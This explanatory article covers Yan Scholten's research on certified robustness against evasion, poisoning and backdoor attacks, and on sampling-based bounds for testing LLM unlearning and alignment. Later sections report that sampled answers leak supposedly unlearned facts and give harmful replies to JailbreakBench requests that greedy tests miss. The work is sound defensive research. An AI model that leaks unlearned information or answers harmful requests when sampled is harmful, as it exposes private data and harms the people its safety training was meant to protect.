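# Yan Scholten's work on certified robustness and on testing whether language models have unlearned

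## Yan Scholten and the idea of a guarantee from random sampling

Yan Scholten is a machine learning researcher at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on guarantees about the behaviour of trained models. Scholten's early papers prove that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, keeps its answer when someone tampers with its input. Since 2024 Scholten has also studied large language models, particularly whether a model trained to forget a piece of information has stopped giving it out. Both lines of work use much the same method, which is to run a model many times with some randomness and then work out which conclusions the results support.

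According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Scholten earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Paderborn University in 2019 and a master's at TUM in 2022. The master's thesis, *Interception Smoothing*, was about graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network by passing messages along its links. Scholten stayed on as a doctoral student under Stephan Günnemann and turned the thesis into a first conference paper, *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, written with Jan Schuchardt and three others for NeurIPS 2022. Scholten was a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University from May to July 2025 and an intern at Microsoft Research in Cambridge from March to June 2026. The doctorate appears to be unfinished, since Scholten's university profile dates it "2022-now" and a TUM group page that already shows teaching for winter 2026/27 lists Scholten as a current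 member.

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists nine papers by Scholten between 2022 and 2026, five of them as first author. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) followed the graph paper and deals with adversaries who alter only some pixels of an image or some nodes of a graph. Two first-author papers appeared at ICLR 2025. One protects conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes containing the true one with a chosen probability, against corrupted data. The other, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024), turns to language models and tests them by sampling many answers to each question instead of one. The fifth first-author paper, at ICLR 2026, proposes partial model collapse, an unlearning method that trains a model on a selection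 of its own answers.

Scholten has co-authored papers on provable robustness for models with built-in symmetries, the expressive power of graph neural networks, generating adversarial images, and attacks that exploit the randomness of a language model's answers. Scholten also co-authored *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026), which is again about certificates. None of these lists includes a paper from the second half of 2026.

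### Attacks and certificates

Small changes to an input can make an accurate classifier wrong. Testers can look for this weakness by attacking the model, but failed attacks don't prove that the model is robust. If a tester alters up to five pixels of an image in a thousand different ways and the classifier's answer never changes, the tester has learned only that those thousand alterations fail. Vastly more alterations are possible, and a better attack may find one that works.

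A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing against known attacks cannot establish this. Scholten and colleagues explain that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while certificates give a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with eight altered pixels and a certificate covers three, the smallest number of altered pixels that can change the prediction is from four to eight. They also warn that stronger attacks may later break heuristic defences for graph neural networks, which come without a proof.

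A certificate holds only within its stated limits, which specify how much an adversary can change and where. A certificate for three pixels gives no guarantee against an adversary who can change four. In an evasion attack, the adversary manipulates the input to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the adversary manipulates the data used to train or calibrate the model, so the damage is done before anyone uses it. A backdoor attack combines the two. The adversary corrupts training examples so that the model learns a hidden reaction, then triggers that reaction with a matching change to a later input.

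Proving robustness to backdoors is harder because a single certificate has to cover randomness in both training and prediction. The 2026 backdoor paper combines the two with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much a change in the data can shift the output of a random procedure. Its experiments certify image classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Randomized smoothing as a vote

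Proving anything directly about a large neural network is difficult. Randomized smoothing avoids this by having the network classify many randomly altered copies of an input and taking a majority vote. The proof is about the stability of the vote and requires almost no information about the network.

For example, a classifier might judge from ten sensor readings whether a machine is sound or faulty, while an adversary can falsify one reading.

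1. Copy the ten readings and hide each one with probability 0.8, so that a copy shows two readings on average.
2. Let the classifier judge the copy, and record its vote.
3. Repeat with fresh random copies, and output the class with the most votes.

A falsified reading can affect only the 20% of copies that include it. In the other 80%, the classifier's input is the same as it would be without the attack. Suppose that without the attack, 75% of the votes are for "sound" and 25% for "faulty". At worst, the adversary flips all 20% from "sound" to "faulty", and "sound" still wins by 55 to 45. This result is a certificate that falsifying any single reading cannot change the output. If the vote had been 65 to 35, the worst case would be 45 to 55 and there would be no certificate, although there might be no working attack either.

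Scholten and colleagues use this argument in the graph paper, where the hidden items are the features of nodes. Write *h* for the probability of hiding an item and *r* for the number of items the adversary controls. The share of votes within the adversary's reach is then

Δ = 1 − *h*^*r*,

and the certificate holds if the winner's share minus Δ exceeds the runner-up's share plus Δ. For two falsified readings Δ is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, which is too much for a 75–25 vote. For four it is 59%. Once Δ reaches one half even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. Hiding more readings pushes that ceiling up, but it also leaves the classifier with less to go on.

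Other versions add noise to the input instead of hiding parts of it. The attack then affects every copy, so the proof considers the least robust classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the resulting guarantee in 2019 for noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a share *p* of the votes, no change whose total size (its Euclidean length) is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can overturn the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a 90% share certifies changes up to 0.64 and a 99% share certifies changes up to 1.16. Scholten and colleagues describe the same trade-off for these versions, that more noise increases the robustness one can certify but lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

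### The bound behind both halves of the work

So far the vote shares have been treated as known. In practice nobody can classify every possible random copy, so the shares have to be estimated from a sample, and the estimate can be wrong. Even if the classifier labels nine out of ten sampled copies "sound", the true share of "sound" votes may be below one half.

The interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934 gives the range of true probabilities compatible with an observed count, at a confidence level the user picks. It assumes only that the draws are independent. At 99% confidence, nine votes out of ten guarantee a true share of at least 49.6%, which is too low to certify anything, while ninety out of a hundred guarantee about 81%. In the graph paper, Scholten and colleagues apply the interval to the top two classes, and their classifier abstains when the two estimates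 are too close to separate.

A certificate of this sort is therefore a proof with a small, known chance of error, written α. With α = 0.01, the procedure is wrong at most one time in a hundred. The error would come from an unlucky draw of copies, and a more skilful attacker does not make it more likely.

In the language model paper Scholten and colleagues turn the interval around. The event of interest is now a leak, meaning an answer that contains information the model was meant to have unlearned, and what matters is how frequent leaks could be at most. They state that their measures rest on bounds already in wide use for certified robustness. A tester asks the same question *n* times, counts *S* leaks, and computes

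upper bound = B(1 − α; *S* + 1, *n* − *S*),

where B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the *q*-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. In words, this is the largest leak probability at which seeing *S* leaks or fewer would still have a chance of at least α. (If every answer leaks, the bound is simply 1.)

The case of no leaks at all needs only school algebra. If each answer leaks with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to α and solving for *p* gives

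upper bound = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

| Answers sampled, none leaking | Upper bound on the leak probability, 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.45% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% |

The paper's experiments use 1,024 answers and α = 0.01 by default, so the lowest bound a model can get on a question is 0.45%. A single leak raises the bound to about 0.65%.

A model may still leak even if no leaks were observed in the sample. If its true leak rate were at the upper bound of 0.45%, a further thousand answers would include at least one leak with a probability of about 99%. The true rate may also be far lower, or zero, and we can't distinguish these cases from the sample. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many answers.

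### Greedy decoding and sampling

Such a bound suits language models because their answers are usually random already. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a prompt has one answer. Sampling picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer can vary between runs.

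In an example from the slides for Scholten's talk at ICLR 2025, a model is asked who Harry Potter's best friends are, which it should have forgotten. Greedy decoding produces "Frank and Sarah", which leaks nothing, but the sampled answers include "Ron and Hermione".

For example, suppose the model gives the first token of its answer these probabilities: Frank 0.60, Peter 0.25, Ron 0.10, Sarah 0.05. A greedy test returns Frank every time, so repeating it adds no information. Under plain sampling, one answer in ten starts with Ron.

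Two common settings change that figure. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. At 0.5, Ron's probability in the example drops from 10% to 2.3%. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability *p*. With *p* = 0.9, it keeps Frank, Peter and Ron. With *p* = 0.8, Frank and Peter are enough, so Ron can no longer appear, even though the model has not changed.

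A bound computed from sampled answers therefore holds only for the settings used to generate them. Scholten and colleagues sampled with *p* = 0.9, and in the unlearning experiments they generated 64 tokens per answer. A service that ran the same model with a looser setting would need a new test. The bound also applies to only one prompt. They acknowledge that they analyse fixed inputs and cannot assess a model's outputs for every possible question, so a reworded question might draw out information that the original did not.

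The leak probability also cannot be computed directly from the model without sampling, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10^300 possible answers of 64 tokens. On the last slide of the talk, Scholten and colleagues conclude that deterministic evaluations, which use greedy decoding, are "inadequate for assessing sensitive applications". This is hard to dispute for a model that people will use with sampling switched on, since a greedy answer is not a random draw and cannot be used to derive a bound of this kind.

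### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information but keeps its other abilities. The information might be a private address, a copyrighted text or a fact that someone has a legal right to have erased. Training a new model without that information would achieve this, but in the blog post *A gentle introduction to collapse-based machine unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) call that far too slow and costly for large language models.

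Unlearning experiments usually start with a forget set of questions the model should no longer be able to answer and a retain set of questions it should still answer. Both are necessary because a model that answered everything with gibberish would pass any test based on the forget set alone.

In the slides for *Turning Model Collapse from a Bug into a Feature for Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues sort earlier methods into two families. Some train the model to reply "I don't know" to the sensitive questions, while others train it directly against the answers it should lose. In the blog post, Scholten and colleagues call training on fixed replies a superficial fix and compare it to painting over a stain.

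Exact unlearning is a stricter standard than the absence of leaks. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define it by comparison with a model retrained from the start without the forget set. Training involves chance and can therefore produce a range of models. Exact unlearning must produce the same range as retraining would, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. They also distinguish removal from suppression, where the model withholds an answer but someone may still be able to recover the information. A low leak bound is evidence about how a model responds to a particular question asked in a particular way, but it cannot by itself show whether the model has lost the information or has only become very unlikely to mention it.

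## Certificates for graphs, images and poisoned data

Scholten's first certificates were for graphs, and the main test case was Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven classes, joined by 7,981 links. A two-layer graph neural network classifies a paper from its own features and from messages sent by papers up to two links away. An attacker who controls a few of those papers can rewrite their features and so send misleading messages to the paper being classified.

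The smoothing certificates available in 2022 covered changes to a few individual features. Each node in Cora-ML is a paper with 2,879 features, so such a certificate is of little use against an attacker who rewrites a whole node.

### Intercepting messages in a graph

Scholten and colleagues randomize the graph in two ways at once. They delete each link with probability *p_d* and mask all the features of each node with probability *p_a*. A message from an attacker's node then reaches the target only if the node escapes masking and every link on at least one path survives. For a node *w*, the chance of this is at most

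Δ_w = (1 − *p_a*) × [1 − ∏_q (1 − (1 − *p_d*)^|*q*|)],

where the product runs over the paths *q* from *w* to the target and |*q*| is the number of links on a path. For several attacking nodes, they combine the largest of these values:

Δ = 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…

Both formulas treat the paths as independent. Real paths often share a link and then fail together, so the formulas can overstate, but never understate, the chance that a message gets through. The certificate is therefore still valid, though it may be weaker than necessary.

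In one Cora-ML experiment with *p_d* = 0.31 and *p_a* = 0.794, the classifier reached 79% accuracy. Suppose that with these settings the top class gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up 30%, and that each attacking node has a single path to the target. The certificate requires 0.70 − Δ > 0.30 + Δ, so Δ must be below 0.20.

| The attacker controls | Δ | Certificate for a 70–30 vote |
|---|---|---|
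| One direct neighbour | 0.142 | Yes |
| Two direct neighbours | 0.264 | No |
| One node two links away | 0.098 | Yes |
| Two nodes two links away | 0.187 | Yes |
| Three nodes two links away | 0.266 | No |
| One direct neighbour and one node two links away | 0.226 | No |

With masking alone, Δ would be 0.206 for any single node within reach, and this vote would have no certificate. Deleting links makes distant attackers less dangerous than near ones. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the target itself, because the attack then doesn't have to cross a link. In the 79% experiment, Scholten and colleagues let the target's own features bypass the masking. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but gives up any guarantee for an attack on the target.

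The certificates were also quick to compute. On Cora-ML they needed about 2,000 random copies and 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to prepare the graph. The 2020 method of Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. Scholten and colleagues suspect that their method needs fewer copies because its guarantee has a fixed upper limit, so estimating a lopsided vote more precisely soon stops improving it.

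Removing links from the graph strengthened the guarantees further. If a node two links away can reach the target by two separate paths, its Δ rises from 0.098 to 0.149, making it slightly more dangerous than a direct neighbour with one path. Scholten and colleagues removed about 8% of the links at test time, reducing them from 15,962 to 14,606 (counting each direction separately). Accuracy stayed at 80%, and they could certify many more predictions against attackers two links away. The guarantee assumes that the attacker acts after the removal and cannot influence which links are removed.

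It also assumes that the defender knows the true graph. An attacker who can add links can create as many new paths as they like, which the certificate does not cover. The certificate also handles only a limited number of attackers. With the settings above, Δ exceeds the limit of one half when there are five attackers among the direct neighbours or seven attackers two links away.

### Noise on a random part of the input

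Masking discards everything about a pixel or node, even if the attacker could only have changed it slightly. Adding noise to the whole input blurs an entire image even when only a few pixels are at risk. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, published a year after the graph paper, Scholten and colleagues combine the two methods. They represent the input as a table whose rows are pixels or nodes, select each row with probability *p*, and add noise only to the selected rows. The attacker may change up to *r* rows, by a total of at most ε.

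They also append a column to the table that marks which rows they selected. This makes the proof much simpler. If at least one attacked row escapes selection, the copy contains the attacker's row unaltered, with a mark showing that it has no noise. No copy of the clean input could look like that, so the votes on clean copies reveal nothing about how the classifier would treat it. Scholten and colleagues assume the worst and write off all such votes. Their share is

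Δ = 1 − *p*^*r*.

In the remaining *p*^*r* of cases, the selection includes every attacked row, and an existing certificate for the chosen noise can bound the attack's effect. The theorem applies this in three steps.

1. Take the top class's share *s* of the votes on the clean input and compute (*s* − Δ)/(1 − Δ).
2. Put this number into the existing certificate, which returns a lower bound on the share after an attack.
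3. Multiply the bound by 1 − Δ. The certificate holds if the result is above one half.

For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the steps reduce to one condition:

ε < σ [Φ⁻¹((*s* − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))].

When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary certificate for noise on the whole input. If the selected rows are masked instead of having noise added, the theorem gives a masking certificate, so both older methods are special cases.

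With three attacked pixels, *p* = 0.85 and σ = 0.5, a 99% share of the votes certifies changes up to 0.62, and a 95% share certifies changes up to 0.25. With noise on the whole image, a 99% share certifies changes up to 1.16. The hierarchical guarantee is therefore weaker at equal noise and equal votes. Any gain has to come from the 15% of pixels that stay clean, which can make the classifier accurate enough to tolerate stronger noise.

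On 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Scholten and colleagues considered attacks on up to three pixels with ε = 0.35. On Cora-ML, they let the attacker delete up to 40 features of one node. In both cases, hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy (the share of predictions that are both correct and certified) than noise or masking alone. Noise on the whole input tended to keep accuracy high but certify fewer predictions, while masking certified more at lower accuracy. The masking method used for graphs was Scholten's own, from 2022.

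The graph comparison is fairer than the image comparison because it used 1,000 random settings for each method and five training runs per setting. The image comparison used 1,000 settings for hierarchical smoothing, 100 for noise and 50 for masking, with one training run each. Hierarchical smoothing has two parameters to tune, which explains the larger search, but a larger search is also more likely to include a lucky run. The method's advantage was greatest when the attacker could change a few pixels or nodes by a large amount. Its certificates still cover only a limited number of attacked rows, which for images is four pixels at *p* = 0.85.

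### Prediction sets that withstand poisoning

Both of these certificates protect a trained model and assume that its training data is trustworthy. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) consider an attacker who tampers with the data used for conformal prediction.

In the usual version of conformal prediction, a trained classifier scores how well each held-out calibration image fits its true class. The user picks a coverage level, say 90%, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. On clean data, this set includes the true class at least 90% of the time, averaged over all images. Poisoned calibration images can move the threshold, and poisoned training images can distort the scores. Scholten and Günnemann therefore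 want two guarantees for each individual prediction set: that an attacker cannot remove a class from it, and that an attacker cannot add one.

Their defence splits the training images into several parts, using a fixed rule based on the sum of each image's pixel values, and trains a separate classifier on each part. The score of a class then depends on how many classifiers vote for it. Inserting, deleting or relabelling one image affects only one part, so an attacker who does this to four images can change at most four votes. Altering an image's content counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Unlike smoothing certificates, the resulting certificate uses no random copies, so it has no chance of error from an unlucky sample, but it requires training to be exactly repeatable.

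They split the calibration data in the same way. Each part yields its own threshold and prediction set, and a class enters the final set only if it appears in enough of these sets. Suppose there are ten parts and the target is 90% coverage. If each set contained the true class with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, requiring a class to appear in at least eight sets would exclude the true class 7% of the time, and requiring at least nine would exclude it 26% of the time. The target permits 10%, so the method requires at least eight.

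The certificate follows from counting how many of the ten sets contain a class, since a class needs eight to be included. Two poisoned calibration images therefore cannot remove a class that appears in all ten sets, and seven cannot add one that appears in none, which is why the guarantees against adding classes are stronger. Each part must also keep at least nine calibration images after any deletions, because 90% coverage is impossible with fewer.

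Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target and 1,000 calibration images.

| Data under attack | Parts | Coverage | Average set size | Certified results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 poisoned images: over 93% of sets cannot lose a class. 15 poisoned images: over 87% cannot gain one |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 poisoned images: over 34% of sets cannot lose a class |
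| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 poisoned images in each: over 31% of sets cannot lose a class |

With 22 calibration parts, a class must appear in at least 18 sets, so any certificate against losing a class can cover at most four poisoned images. Because the average size is below one, at least 6% of the sets are empty and contain no class that could be lost.

Training data are much harder to protect. The prediction sets are over three times as large, and about a third of them have a guarantee against four poisoned images out of 50,000. The problem is worse with more classes. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, splitting the training data into ten parts cut each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average prediction set grew to more than 42 classes. With 100 parts, starting from models already trained on another image collection reduced the average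 from about 43 classes to 18, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that collection.

Scholten and Günnemann's claim that the merged sets keep their coverage on clean data has a weakness. Their proof, in the appendix, treats the separate sets as independent because their calibration parts do not overlap. This makes the thresholds independent, but all the sets are built from the same scores for the same test image. If the true class of an unusual image scores very low, all the sets are likely to miss it.

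The difference can push coverage below the target. Suppose each of ten parts has 99 calibration images and a threshold that gives its own set exactly 90% coverage. The true class enters the merged set if its score reaches the eighth-lowest of the ten thresholds, which is higher on average than a single threshold. If no scores are tied, the merged set's coverage is about 88%. Measured coverage in the experiments stayed above 90%, perhaps because thresholds from small calibration parts are rounded cautiously and tied scores make the sets larger. The certificates against poisoning hold without the independence assumption because they depend only on how many votes an attacker can change.

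### Poisoned graphs and backdoors

Splitting the training data had already worked well for ordinary image classification. Levine and Feizi introduced the method in 2021 as Deep Partition Aggregation. Using 1,000 parts, they certified 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 392 changed labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that graphs have far less data to split. Scholten is one of the paper's three equal first authors.

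Cora-ML has 843 training labels in their setup, so splitting them into 80 parts leaves about ten labels in each. Accuracy then falls from 79% to around 40%. Splitting the links is no better, because beyond about 50 parts the nodes have almost no connections left. A network that ignores links reaches 74% on Cora-ML, and attacks on the links can't affect it. A certificate against such attacks is therefore no use if the certified model is less accurate than that.

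Gosch and colleagues address this by filling in the missing data separately within each part. They spread the known labels along the links, add the model's most confident predictions as further labels, and connect nodes that the model confidently places in the same class. These additions use only the possibly poisoned data already in that part, so one poisoned label or link still affects only one vote. Accuracy typically recovers to between 70% and 80%. For attacks on links, they use 800 parts, which in principle allows certificates against up to 400 changes.

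Unlike the 2022 certificate, this one covers added links, but it applies to tampering before training and not to attacks on a finished model. It also relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class, and filling in links takes too much computation on large graphs. When the attacker can poison both labels and links, the smaller graphs can be split into only about ten parts, and the certificate gives hardly any protection against even one change.

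Gosch and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lai and others that uses randomized smoothing to certify graph models against injected nodes. They compare their own results with those of a 2025 method by Li and others that splits graph data, and find that method's certified accuracy against changed links is lower than the accuracy of a network without links.

In the May 2026 preprint *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann protect training with either Deep Partition Aggregation or DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to every update. They add randomized smoothing at test time. They describe each stage by its privacy profile, a curve that bounds how far a change in the data can shift the stage's output, and combine the curves numerically into a single certificate.

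## Testing unlearning and alignment with many sampled answers instead of one

Most services that run a language model sample its answers, but researchers have mostly tested such models on a single greedy answer. Scholten and colleagues address this mismatch in an ICLR 2025 paper that the conference chose for an oral presentation. If a leak appears in one answer in ten, someone who asks the question ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it. One leak can do as much damage as many for some information, and Scholten and colleagues give social security numbers and passwords as examples.

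Scholten and coauthors want an unlearning test to measure how much a model has unlearned and to be efficient enough to run. It should also reflect the risk that the model leaks information when it samples its answers, and it should come with a guarantee. They think the usual greedy tests meet only the first two requirements.

### Four bounds from one set of answers

Their own test has three steps.

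1. Sample *n* answers to one question.
2. Give each answer a score between 0 (no leak) and 1 (a complete leak).
3. Compute an upper bound from the scores that holds with probability at least 1 − α.

If scores can only be 0 or 1, the third step is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which cannot go below 0.45% with the default settings of 1,024 answers and α = 0.01.

Many scores are fractions, such as the share of a reference answer's words that reappear in the model's answer. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer scores above some threshold *x*:

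upper bound = (share of sampled answers scoring above *x*) + ε, where ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2*n*).

The margin ε comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality of 1956, which limits how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one, whatever the true one is. With the same defaults, ε is 4.7%, so the bound is 4.7% even if none of the 1,024 answers scores above the threshold. This is about ten times the lowest possible value of the binary bound.

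In return, the general bound holds for every threshold *x* at once, so the tester can choose *x* after seeing the scores. A tester who fixes one threshold beforehand can count every answer above it as a leak and use the binary bound, which brings the floor back to 0.45%. The general bound would need about 114,000 answers to get that low, because its margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The third bound limits the mean score. With a fine grid of thresholds, it is close to the sampled mean plus 0.051 at the default settings. If a question's sampled answers score 0.21 on average, the bound is about 0.26.

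The fourth bound limits the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary around their mean. Its calculation splits the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and assumes that the scores in each interval lie as far from the mean as the other bounds allow. This bound can be very loose. If all 1,024 answers score 0.2, the observed standard deviation is zero, but the bound is still about 0.21, because up to 5% of the model's possible answers might score much higher without appearing in the sample.

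For everyday use during development, Scholten and colleagues propose a simpler number without a guarantee, the expectation-deviation or ED score:

ED = sampled mean + 2 × sampled standard deviation.

The unlearning experiments use a factor of 2, which a tester can raise for riskier applications. The score penalizes models whose answers vary, but it can still miss rare and serious leaks. Suppose one model always gives a harmless answer that scores 0.2 for shared wording, while another scores 0 except for one answer in 1,024 that reveals the whole secret. The first has an ED score of 0.20 and the second 0.06, although only the second has leaked anything.

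### Leaks about Harry Potter

The first experiment used Llama-2-Who-is-Harry-Potter, a model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. Scholten and colleagues asked it questions from an existing set that pairs each question with keywords, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword.

Judged by the greedy answers, the unlearning appeared to have worked. But with 1,024 sampled answers per question, the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A bound that high requires roughly 80 leaks, so about 8% or more of the sampled answers to each of these questions contained the keyword.

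Keyword matching can count a lucky guess as a leak. Scholten and colleagues had no version of Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter on which to measure how often guessing alone produces the right keyword. Even so, the experiment is good evidence for their main argument, because the greedy test found no leaks and sampling found many.

### Scores on fictitious authors

The other unlearning experiments used *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). Unlearning is hard to study because nobody knows exactly what a language model has read among trillions of words. TOFU avoids this problem by using biographies of 200 fictitious authors, which GPT-4 invented along with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove some of them, called the forget set. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the standard tasks as removing 2,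 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can easily make a retrained model by repeating the training without the forget set.

The usual score on TOFU is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, possibly with gaps, in both the model's answer and the reference answer. The recall version divides the length of this sequence by the length of the reference answer.

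ROUGE-L measures shared wording, which can be very different from shared information. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The 13-word reference answer repeats these details before giving the name, Moshe Ben-David. In an example from *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a retrained model repeated most of the question and named the author as Amos Golan. This wrong answer contains 10 of the 13 reference words in order, a recall of 77%. The correct name alone would have a recall of 15%. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore prefer scores based on whether an answer implies the true one.

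Scholten and colleagues used ROUGE-L to test four existing unlearning methods on Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023. Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and gradient difference (GD) adds ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also trains the model away from the forgotten answers, with a copy of the original model as a reference point. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal representation of the forgotten material towards a random vector. These are the results for the task that removes 20 authors:

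| Method | Greedy score | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation | ED score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| GD | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| GA | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The ED scores are higher than the greedy scores only because they add two standard deviations to the mean, and a single greedy answer has no standard deviation to add. The sampled mean is below the greedy score for all four methods, so the average sampled answer shared slightly less wording with the reference than the greedy answer did, though for RMU the drop is considerable. Scholten and colleagues nonetheless take the higher ED scores as a sign that the models still contain the information.

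That makes the comparison weak evidence of leaks. A model that had never seen a fictitious author would also vary its wording between answers, so its ED score would probably also be above its greedy score. Detecting a leak requires checking whether the highest-scoring answers contain the secret, which can't be determined from an average of ROUGE-L scores.

A retrained model would have helped here as well, but the results don't include one. In the TOFU experiments in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), with 10 and 20 authors removed, several established unlearning methods left models with ROUGE-L scores well below the retrained model's, because their answers were mostly nonsense. A score of 0.2 could therefore mean successful unlearning, a damaged model or a remaining leak, depending on what the retrained model scores.

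Scholten and colleagues make a better argument with their results for single questions. They found pairs of unlearned models with the same greedy score on a question but clearly different distributions of sampled scores. A greedy test cannot distinguish these models, even though one may be much more likely than the other to produce a high-scoring answer.

### Harmful requests

The same procedure works for alignment if the score measures harm instead of leaked information. Scholten and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a collection for testing safety training, and gave them to Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7b-1.5 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3. They again sampled 1,024 answers per request, this time of 128 tokens each. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer was toxic.

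Scholten and colleagues plot one request in detail for each of the three models, and in all three cases the sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer. Across all 100 requests, the greedy answers generally made the models look robust, but the bounds from sampling did not support that conclusion for any of the models. In the slides for the ICLR talk, they conclude that a model aligned under a deterministic test may not be aligned when it samples.

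The TOFU results probably differ because the greedy answers there already shared some wording with the reference, so random variation could lower the score as easily as raise it. If the greedy answer is instead a refusal with a toxicity near zero, other answers can only be equally harmless or worse, so any variation raises the average. The same is true of the Harry Potter questions, where the greedy answers didn't leak. Greedy tests are thus most misleading when their result is close to perfect, which is also when a developer is most likely to release the model.

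Scholten and colleagues make one claim that goes further than these experiments. They write in the paper's list of contributions that sampling breaks all leading unlearning methods and aligned models, "retrieving most if not all of the unlearned or toxic information". The abstract on their project page has a similar phrase, but the final ICLR abstract leaves it out.

The Harry Potter result does not establish "most", because the bound put the leak probability at 10% or less for 62% of the questions. Some of these questions may have leaked occasionally, but the 38% figure doesn't show how many. The TOFU scores measure overlap in wording and cannot be converted into a share of information retrieved. There is good support for the more modest claim that greedy answers can hide leaks and harmful answers that ordinary sampling brings out.

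### Other settings and other prompts

All of these experiments used a top-p of 0.9, and this setting can determine whether a leak appears. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied top-p and temperature separately on TOFU and found that top-p mattered more. With top-p at 0.2, raising the temperature hardly changed the leakage, while raising top-p to 1 produced leaks even at a low temperature.

They also show this for the author from Tel Aviv, using the worst of 128 answers from a model unlearned with NPO. With *p* = 0.2, that answer contained the name Amos Golan, but with *p* = 1 and the same temperature, it contained Moshe Ben-David. This is more direct evidence of a TOFU leak than a higher ED score, and it suggests that tests with *p* = 0.9 may miss leaks that occur when a service uses no such cutoff.

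Reisizadeh and colleagues also object that Scholten's evaluation scores each answer separately and averages the results, instead of measuring how the risk grows when someone keeps asking. This is a fair criticism of the mean and the ED score, but it applies less to the binary bound, because the chance of at least one leak in any number of attempts can be calculated from the leak probability.

A guarantee for many prompts together is harder to get because each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 63%. The standard correction is to divide α by the number of prompts.

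| Prompts covered together | Floor of the binary bound | Floor of the general bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.90% | 6.7% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 7.2% |

The correction loosens the binary bound only slightly. It matters for a claim such as "none of these questions leaks more than 1% of the time", but has almost no effect on the 38% figure for Harry Potter, since only about one bound in a hundred should be wrong without it. Computing time is a bigger drawback. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions means generating 409,600 answers, or about 26 million tokens at 64 tokens each, while a greedy test needs 400 answers.

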